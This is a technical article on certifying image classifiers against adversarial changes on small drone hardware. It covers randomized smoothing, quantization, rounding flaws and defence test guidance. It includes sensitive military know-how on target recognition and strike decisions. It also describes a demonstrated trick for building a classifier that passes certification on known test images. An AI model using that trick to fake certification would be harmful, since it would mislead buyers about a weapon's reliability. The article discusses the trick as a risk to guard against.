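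The team timed the method on a desktop Intel processor. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took 55.8 seconds, compared with 194.4 seconds for the 32-bit network, so the method was 3.5 times as fast. On Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, it was 5.4 times as fast, cutting the time from 159.9 to 29.5 seconds.

The CIFAR-10 speed-up is useful for video even though the total times are long. At these speeds, the 32-bit network can finish 17 passes in one frame and the 8-bit network 59, which raises the largest radius possible per frame from 0.43σ to 1.22σ by the formula for unanimous votes. Quantization makes each pass faster but doesn't reduce the sample count. On an iPhone 11, the 32-bit version took more than eight minutes per CIFAR-10 image. If the team's claimed fourfold to fivefold speed-up holds there too, the integer version would still need about two minutes.

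Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy close to that of the 32-bit network, with slight losses in a few cases. But they count only the images on which the vote did not abstain, which is more generous than the usual definition. A network that abstained on every difficult image would score well, so these figures can't be compared with those of Cohen and colleagues.

The certificates are also approximate because, as Voráček and Hein point out, the radius comes from a continuous Gaussian distribution while the noise is discrete.

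### How rounding produces false certificates

Ordinary floating-point smoothing has a more serious flaw, because rounding can break an assumption behind the smoothing theorem. The theorem relies on the overlap between noisy copies of an image and noisy copies of its altered version. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the result, and the last digits keep a trace of the original value. A base network can use this trace to distinguish the two sets of copies, even when they should overlap almost completely under the theorem.

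Voráček and Hein built a very simple example for a single pixel with a value a of 210/255. The classifier answers 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. In floating-point arithmetic it held on practically every noisy copy of a, but on only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certified the answer 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a. The black pixel is only 0.82 away, and its answer is 0.

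The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could use such a classifier for those images and a normal one for all other inputs. The product would pass the buyer's certification test but be no more robust in the field than the normal classifier. Keeping the test images secret would make this fraud much harder.

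The fix is to generate each noisy pixel directly as a whole number. Before the test, the developer uses high-precision arithmetic to compute how often a value drawn from a bell curve centred on zero would round to each whole number, and stores the results in a table. The software then uses the table to convert a random 64-bit integer into a noise value, which it adds to the pixel value without rounding error. Because the rounding is now a fixed step in front of the network, it counts as part of the base network, and the original theorem applies.

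On honest networks the repair changes very little. In a comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy with and without it differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The time depends on whether the tester reuses the noise:

| Time per image on a V100 server card | Standard smoothing | Repaired, one set of noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
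| ImageNet, 10,000 samples | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

A laboratory can reuse its noise with almost no extra computation, but a drone that an enemy might capture should draw new noise. Drawing it for a capped vote of 1,000 on a thumbnail image would add about 0.2 seconds at the speed in the table, and probably more on a small processor. Voráček and Hein attribute the slow sampling to its implementation, so better software might reduce the delay.

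The repaired method also suits an integer-only chip, since the noisy images already consist of whole numbers. These numbers can fall well outside the range 0 to 255, so an 8-bit network would need them rounded more coarsely or clipped first. This could lower the network's accuracy but wouldn't invalidate the certificate.

### Interval training for 8-bit networks

Interval bound propagation adapts to integers more easily than a Lipschitz bound does. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so a value inside an interval stays between the interval's ends after all three are rounded or clipped. Lechner and colleagues added both operations to the interval rules and trained networks with 8-bit weights and activations on the resulting bounds, so the certificate applies to the integer network itself.

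On two sets of small grey images, the method worked well. The radii are ℓ∞ distances in integer steps.

| Data set | Accuracy without attack | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The best earlier method for quantized networks certified 53% and 36% at radius 4. It relied on constraint solvers, which took an average of 90 and 49 seconds per image on smaller networks.

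Lechner and colleagues used a more thorough verifier that runs on a graphics processor. When the intervals are inconclusive and an attack finds no counterexample, the verifier splits the set of permitted images in half and checks each half. The search must eventually end because an integer image can take only a finite number of values. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, splitting hardly helped. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, it reduced the share of undecided images from 19.23% to 18.51%. A drone could therefore run only the interval check and lose very few certificates.

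The method failed on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, one training setting produced a network with 83.1% accuracy that certified no images. Another certified 28.4% of images at radius 1, but its accuracy without attack was only 30.0%. The team traced the problem to clipping during training. The ends of the intervals hit the limits of the 8-bit range, where the gradient is zero, so the network stopped learning from them. Larger networks did no better. The team suggests that adjusting the number range during training might help, but 8-bit interval training is not yet usable for camera images.

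### Reusing the votes of the original network

A developer who has certified a smoothed network and then quantizes it can save some of the work of starting again. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, used the fact that the two networks give the same label to nearly all noisy copies. The developer runs the new network on some of the same copies as before and computes an upper bound ζ on how often the labels differ. If the original network gives the winning class at least a share p of the votes, the new one gives it at least p − ζ, so the certified radius is

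R = σ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

The developer needs to store only the original labels and the seeds that regenerate the noise. For 8-bit quantization, ζ averaged 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet.

The method saves time because measuring how often a rare event happens takes fewer samples than measuring a common one. In one of the team's examples, estimating a share of 5% to a given precision took 41,500 samples, while a share of 50% took 216,900. Suppose the original vote established a p of at least 0.90, and the quantized network disagrees on one of 1,000 copies. Then ζ is 0.009, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. A fresh vote of 1,000 with 900 in favour would certify only about 1.12σ at the same total failure probability of 0.002, which is the sum of the two estimates' risks.

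When p is close to 1, a fresh vote is just as efficient, so the algorithm switches to that. The gains were larger with heavy noise because it lowers p. In the best case, an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the time for 500 images fell from 2.91 to 0.71 hours. On ImageNet, two comparisons showed speedups of 1.24 and 1.33 times, and the longer one still took 40.58 hours, down from 53.93. Pruning 20% of the weights changed more labels, and in some of those tests the method was slower than starting from scratch.

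All these comparisons match the two methods on average certified radius, the measure that Sun and colleagues criticised, so they don't show how much time a developer would save at a particular required radius. The method is also usable only in the laboratory, because it needs stored votes for the same image and a drone has none for a scene its camera has just recorded.

### A pruned radar classifier on a small board

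The best published example of shrinking a military classifier for small hardware aims at robustness without certifying it. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, designed radar target classifiers together with the FPGA circuits that run them. They started with adversarial training, which uses PGD to attack the training images and teaches the network the correct labels anyway. They then pruned one channel at a time:

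1. Estimate how much time, memory or circuitry the FPGA would save without each channel.
2. Divide that saving by a measure of the channel's importance, and remove the channel with the highest result.
3. Attack the smaller network with PGD, and stop if its accuracy under attack has fallen by more than 5% of the starting value.

The team saved several networks along the way, briefly retrained them and converted them to 8-bit integers. The table gives the results for MSTAR on the ZCU104, a small FPGA board that the team compares to the chips used in satellites.

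| Network | Time per image | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, unpruned | 2.55 ms | 92.02% | 74.72% |
| AlexNet, pruned for speed | 0.49 ms | 91.63% | 71.59% |
| Attn-CNN, unpruned | 17.38 ms | 97.53% | 75.71% |
| Attn-CNN, pruned for speed | 3.33 ms | 97.15% | 70.76% |

The pruned AlexNet runs five times as fast and loses about three points of accuracy under attack, which is a good trade. The last column measures resistance only to PGD, and the pruning used the same type of attack to decide when to stop, so the networks may have lost more of their resistance to other attacks. None of the networks has a certificate for any image.

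This test tries only some of the possible attacks, and certifying the model against all of them would be very hard. PGD could change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels, which is an ℓ2 distance of up to 4.0 on an image of 128 by 128 pixels. A unanimous vote over 1,000 noisy copies certifies a distance of at most 2.46σ, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. Covering 4.0 would therefore need a σ of at least 1.6 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to hide most of the image.

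The speed gain also depends on the hardware. On a larger FPGA, pruning cut the 8-bit AlexNet's running time from 0.984 to 0.219 milliseconds, because the team built the circuits to match the remaining channels. On a workstation graphics card, the same pruning cut it only from 0.405 to 0.395 milliseconds. Jetsons also use graphics processors, so the FPGA gain probably won't carry over to them.

Smoothing could still benefit from passes this fast and economical. In a separate run at a lower clock speed, AlexNet took 0.94 milliseconds and 2.82 millijoules per image on the small board. The following power figures assume a video feed of 30 frames per second:

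| Passes per frame | Average power | Computing time per frame on one board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 W | 0.94 ms |
| 35 | 3 W | 33 ms |
| 100 | 8.5 W | 94 ms |

The road-sign pipeline would need about 310 watts for 100 passes per frame. The 8.5 watts would have to be split among three boards, though, because one board can't finish 100 passes within a frame. Certifying only occasional frames is more realistic. A vote of 1,000 with a pilot sample of 100 would use 3.1 joules and take one second, in which a drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour would travel 34 metres.

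The team trained the AlexNet in this example on PGD attacks, not on images with random noise, so its votes under smoothing might be too divided to certify anything. A version of the same size retrained on noisy images would need the same time and energy, but its accuracy is unknown. The time and power figures come from the chip maker's design software, so the whole board may well draw more power.

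### Recertifying every update

Each new version of a network has to be tested again in the laboratory. Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with 100,000 samples each would take about 1,500 GPU-hours at the speed of Cohen and colleagues' desktop graphics card, or about 1,200 at the V100 speed reported by Voráček and Hein.

In 2026 the Pentagon set a goal of fielding new models within 30 days. If that deadline applied to a drone's target classifier, testing on one card would miss it by more than a month, but three cards would finish in three weeks. Smaller tests would take less time. The table assumes 1.1 milliseconds per pass for every method, although the networks differ.

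| Certificate | Passes per image | Time for 50,000 images on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 100,000 samples | 100,100 | 1,500 hours |
| Smoothing, 1,000 samples | 1,100 | 17 hours |
| PatchCleanser, all pairs of 36 masks | 666 | 10 hours |
| Interval bounds | about 2 | 2 minutes |
| Lipschitz bound | 1 | 1 minute |

If the drone will cap its vote at 1,000 samples, a test with 1,000 samples is also more relevant, because it shows how often the drone itself could issue a certificate. A larger sample would measure radii that the drone can never confirm.

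Each surrogate imitates a particular base network, so an update to that network would require a new surrogate. Preparing one for RRISE would take 150 to 300 hours at the same speed. ProxC needs only a new threshold, which its standard version can compute from 500 images with a million passes, in less than 20 minutes.

The number of versions is likely to be a bigger problem than the time needed to certify each one. A developer who compares five degrees of pruning on four types of processor has 20 functions to certify. With 100,000 samples per image, this would take about 30,000 GPU-hours and occupy more than 40 GPUs for the full 30 days. A sensible developer would compare the candidates on a few hundred images and run the full test only on the versions that ship.

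The laboratory also has to run exactly the function that the device will run. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and a compiler may choose a different order for each chip. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the sum overflows. An 8-bit network with fixed rounding rules can therefore compute the same function on a server and on a drone, and the developer can check this by comparing the two machines' outputs bit for bit. The server still needs fast software for the integer version. Ugare and colleagues had to run their 8-bit networks on ordinary processors because their software did not support such networks on graphics cards, which is partly why 500 ImageNet images took them up to 54 hours.

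## Certifying before delivery or during the mission

The laboratory's certificates cover only its test images, even if the server and the drone compute exactly the same function. Whether certification can also work during the mission depends on what the fielded device runs.

### What the fielded device runs

A certificate for a smoothed classifier does not apply to a drone that, to save time, runs the base network once per frame. Cohen and colleagues point out that adding random noise to an image almost never produces a copy close to the original. At σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies of a 32 by 32 colour thumbnail lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from it. A base network could label every image within a distance of 10 as a truck and everything further away as a tank. The vote over noisy copies would then be unanimous for "tank" and earn a large certified radius, while a single run on the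 original image would return "truck". Real networks rarely behave this way, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

Adding noise before the single run gives a weak guarantee. If 99% of noisy copies get the label "tank" and an enemy moves the image by 0.25, at least 91% will still get that label under the worst-case formula given earlier. A single noisy run is therefore right at least 91% of the time, but nothing shows which answers are wrong. A buyer can detect the missing vote by timing the drone, since one that answers in the time of a single forward pass isn't taking a vote.

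If the drone does hold the vote, the offline results estimate its certified accuracy on similar images. The 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported at a radius of 0.5 came from 500 ImageNet images, so the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that images in the field resemble the test set. If they do, the vote correctly classifies about half of them and protects those answers against any change of up to 0.5, apart from the small failure probability and forced abstentions. The drone can't identify which images those are, because it doesn't compute a radius for each one.

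A drone that also computes a radius can reject images whose radius is too small. Only this third design gives the operator a certificate during the mission, and it requires running CERTIFY or one of its faster variants on board.

A device can certify the predictions of Lipschitz-bounded and interval-trained networks in one or two forward passes, so the claim that certification is possible only offline applies mainly to randomized smoothing and exact verifiers. For smoothing, whether the claim holds depends on how many noisy copies of each input the device can classify.

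### What a radius on a live image shows

The enemy may already have altered the image that the drone certifies. The certificate still helps, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, because the model would have given the same answer for any original within the certified radius.

The enemy may still be able to stop the device from certifying its answer. A change of a given size can shrink the radius by up to that size, so an image is sure to keep a radius of r under an attack of size r only if it started with at least 2r. Certified accuracy at 2r in the offline test therefore predicts how often the device can still certify a correct answer at r while under attack. Cohen and colleagues' 37% at a radius of 1.0 means that roughly 37% of similar images would keep a correct answer with a radius of 0.5 under any attack of up to 0.5, if the device took as many votes as the laboratory did.

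A certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that returns the same class for every image with 75% of the votes, so every image gets a radius of 0.67σ. A wrong answer caused by an attack can also pass the check. If the enemy altered the image by a distance of 1.0 and the drone checks only a radius of 0.5, the altered image may lie far enough inside the wrong class to pass.

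### Certifying every frame

A ten-minute flight at 30 frames per second produces 18,000 frames. If the drone certifies each frame at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 18. To keep the chance of any false certificate during the flight below 0.001, the designer can set α for each frame to 0.001 divided by the number of frames.

As before, a much smaller α requires few extra votes. The table gives the number of unanimous votes needed to certify a radius of 1.5σ, excluding the pilot sample. The times are for SqueezeNet classifying thumbnails on a Jetson Orin Nano.

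| Certificates attempted per flight | α for each | Votes for each | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 134 | 0.45 s |
| 450 (every frame of a 15-second approach) | 0.0000022 | 189 | 28 s |
| 18,000 (every frame of the flight) | 0.000000056 | 242 | 24 minutes |

Certifying every frame of a ten-minute flight would take 24 minutes of computing, even with one of the smallest networks, tiny images and perfect agreement among the votes. At the road-sign pipeline's 9.73 milliseconds per pass, the same votes would take almost 12 hours.

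A drone that tries one frame after another until one passes has to divide α by the largest number of attempts it allows, not by the number of certificates it uses, because each attempt could pass by chance.

The figure of 18 is also an upper limit, because the error rate reaches α only when an image's true radius is just below the claimed one. With 100 votes, an image whose true radius is 1.0σ gets a certificate for 1.5σ about three times in 100 million. Most false certificates would therefore overstate the radius only slightly, and an enemy could exploit such a certificate only with a change almost as large as it claims to cover.

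### Where a proof before delivery is enough

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision table takes up about 2 gigabytes, too much for many avionics computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Running a network once takes about 13,000 multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for ResNet-50.

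In 2017 Katz and colleagues used an exact verifier called Reluplex to check these networks over whole regions of input. One property they checked is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Reluplex proved this for most of the networks. The proof covers every combination of values in the region, tested or not, so the aircraft needs no certificate in flight and runs the network just once.

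This works because the inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can describe a dangerous situation as five ranges of these quantities and work out the right answer from the geometry, so the proof also shows that the model's answer is correct. Nobody can write down which combinations of 150,528 pixel values show a tank. Image certificates therefore start from individual images, and a drone's camera keeps capturing new ones during the mission.

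The other obstacle is network size. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is enough for some safety-critical uses. It also warns of the rounding problem described earlier. A proof over a region also does not protect against false sensor readings. If an enemy fakes the other aircraft's position, the network's response will be safe for the faked position but may not be for the real one.

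A weapon with a camera could still use this kind of proof for part of its software. The rule that decides whether to continue an attack might depend on only a few values, such as the predicted class, the certified radius, the distance to the target and the state of the radio link. A developer could verify that rule for all possible combinations of those values before delivery, whatever the image classifier does. The guidebook mentions a similar division for simulation, in which a monitor supervises a machine-learning component and testers model the monitor in more detail than the component.

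### Certifying only some of the answers

Since a small drone can't certify every frame, the designer must choose when to certify and what happens when a certificate fails. The table compares the options, again for SqueezeNet and thumbnails on an Orin Nano. A full certificate here means a pilot sample of 100 and a capped vote of 1,000.

| Option | Time needed | Communications needed |
|---|---|---|
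| Certify only at decision points | 0.37 s per decision | None |
| Cheap check, with a full certificate if it fails | About a millisecond if the check passes; reserve 0.37 s | None |
| Send the image to a vehicle or ground station | About 0.2 s, plus the reply | A two-way link throughout |
| Refer a rejected image to a person | Several seconds | A two-way link and a free operator |
| Fall back on a safe default | None after the rejection | None |

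Certificates are easiest to run at decision points. Ten full certificates take less than four seconds of computing over the whole flight, and the designer only has to define what counts as a decision, such as locking onto a target or committing to a strike. This approach is weak between decisions. After the drone certifies "tank", an ordinary tracker has to keep following the same tank, and an enemy who can divert the tracker doesn't need to fool the classifier.

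Running a quick check first, and a slower one only if it fails, lowers the average computation. ProxC's fallback version cut the number of passes from 2,000 to an average of 829 at a radius of 0.14, but its guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend it for jobs that can tolerate a limited share of errors, such as auditing large data sets or monitoring a model's robustness. Choosing a target can't tolerate those errors, so a small Lipschitz-bounded network would make a safer check, because its guarantee is pointwise and applies to each input individually. But the drone would have to store two networks, and the enemy could still force it to run the slower check by making the quick one fail.

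Sending images to a remote computer helps only when the board is slow or the image is large, and it fails when the enemy jams the link. A link of one megabit per second can send a raw 3-kilobyte thumbnail in 25 milliseconds, and a desktop card needs about 0.17 seconds for the 1,100 passes. The Orin Nano could do the same work itself in 0.37 seconds, so the gain is small. A Raspberry Pi 4 running SqueezeNet would need 7.6 seconds, so using the link would save a lot of time. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 1.2 seconds to send over the same link. Lossy compression is faster but discards detail, so the certificate would cover changes to the compressed image rather than to what the camera recorded.

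A person can often recognise an image that a network misclassifies because of pixel noise, but operators could have many images to check. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, smoothing with 2,000 passes failed to certify 30% of clean images at a radius of 0.14 and 45% at 0.5. At those rates, a drone that makes ten decisions per flight would refer three to five to an operator even without an attack, and an operator in charge of 20 drones would receive 60 to 90 referrals. If each referral took ten seconds, a drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour would cover 333 metres while it waited.

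If no link is available, the drone needs a default action. A surveillance drone can circle and photograph the vehicle again, but a munition on its final approach can only continue or break off. If it continues, the certificate has no effect, and if it breaks off, an enemy who can make certificates fail can save the target. Commanders should know about this weakness, but breaking off is still the better default where a wrong identification could kill civilians.

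### The case against treating certification as security

*Position*, the 2025 paper by Cullen and colleagues, argues that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". The argument rests on the fact that a radius measures the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. Clean and attacked images can both have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

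This goes too far in one respect, because a valid certificate does establish that either the enemy's change was larger than r or it made no difference to the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to stay within the certified distance. Zargarbashi and colleagues defend certificates on the same condition, so the disagreement is over whether anyone can know the attacker's limit. A missing certificate is a good reason not to rely on the answer, but it isn't a reliable sign of attack, since 30% of clean images in the experiment above had none.

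For drones, though, there is good reason to doubt that attackers will stay within the assumed limit, since patches, nets and plastic sheets all change the image by more than the usual radii. Cullen and colleagues add that standard certificates are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an object. A certificate for small ℓ2 changes would be more useful against an enemy who has broken into the video feed and wants to go unnoticed.

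Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" may lead users of certifiably robust models to neglect other protection. They consider two replies, that partial protection is better than none and that researchers are writing for technical users who understand the limits. They respond that such models will spread to people who don't understand the limits, and that marketing the models as proof of resilience will breed complacency. They offer no study of how users of certified models behave, so this remains a plausible prediction. A military buyer can guard against complacency by writing the radius, the distance measure and the excluded attacks into the same sentence of the contract as the word "certified".

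Cullen and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely compare the time and memory that different certificates need, and that a radius of 2, say, means little unless the user knows how far apart the images in that data set lie. Both complaints apply to target recognition, where most certified results still come from everyday photographs. They are more optimistic about smoothing, because smoothing's votes can run in parallel on any number of graphics processors. That helps in a laboratory, but a drone has only one small processor, which is already busy with other work.

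### What published test guidance asks for

The most detailed public requirements are American. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, with a focus on supervised learning, which is how most image classifiers are trained. It lists robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what testers should measure. Live-fire testing must include evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system. The manual doesn't require a certified radius, so a programme could meet the evasion requirement by testing with attacks alone.

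The manual requires testers to deploy the trained model to a planned mix of live and simulated environments, to the planned operational hardware and software, or to another operational environment. Any one of these is enough, so this clause alone does not require a test on the fielded board. Other clauses require testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system, so the real board will probably be involved at some point. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for a different platform.

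The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developer. This rule may not have been written with certification in mind, but it would help by guarding against the fraud with known test images that Voráček and Hein demonstrated. The manual also calls for testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to a safer mode when it performs badly. A failed runtime certificate could be one trigger for this.

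Two American guidebooks cover earlier stages of testing. The AI guidebook's chapter on formal methods states that mathematical proof, where it applies, gives higher confidence than testing alone, but the chapter sets no radius for image classifiers. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing and runtime assurance among its methods. Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and switching to a safe backup when needed, so a runtime certificate would fit easily into that monitoring.

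The British position is harder to establish. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on the subject is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* bases assurance on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and stresses that assurance does not guarantee trustworthiness or complete safety. Assurance in this sense has a different aim from a mathematical guarantee, though a certificate could count as one piece of evidence for it.

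NATO's public commitment is even more general. Lawfare reports that the alliance's revised AI strategy seeks to ensure that all AI systems follow a verifiable framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. That leaves the choice of method open, so a buyer who wants a certified radius or a test on the actual board should require it in the contract.

### What an acceptance test has to fix

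A contract that asks only for a "certifiably robust" classifier lets the vendor choose the easiest conditions. The required radius and the distance measure come first, and both should follow from an analysis of what an enemy could do to the image. The test then has to fix at least seven further conditions:

| Condition | What can go wrong if the contract leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Sample count n | The vendor certifies with 100,000 votes and the drone takes 100 |
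| Noise level σ | The vendor raises σ to enlarge the radius, and accuracy on ordinary images falls |
| Failure probability α | The figure applies to each image, while the buyer assumes that it covers a whole flight |
| Number precision | The laboratory certifies a 32-bit network and the drone runs an 8-bit version |
| Board | The vendor times the vote on a faster module of the same family |
| Power mode | The test runs at full power, but the drone limits the processor to save energy and heat |
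| Worst-case latency | The vendor reports an average from a cool, idle board |

Suppose a drone makes up to ten certified identifications per flight and must resist ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25 in a thumbnail. The contract could specify σ = 0.25, a pilot sample of 100, a vote of 1,000 and α = 0.0001 for each identification. The drone would issue a certificate once about 88% of the votes agree. The buyer should run this test on the production board with the final 8-bit network, and repeat it after every update to the model or the compiler.

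The timing test should reproduce the worst conditions in flight, including heat, other software running at the same time and the drone's actual power mode. If the vote can stop early, the test set should include both borderline and attacked images. If 3,000 representative runs all finish on time, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will be late.

The test should also cover the random noise, because an enemy must not be able to predict it. If a small board starts from the same random seed each time it powers on, an enemy who captures one drone could predict the noise in all the others. The tester can check for this by restarting the board several times and comparing the noise from each run.
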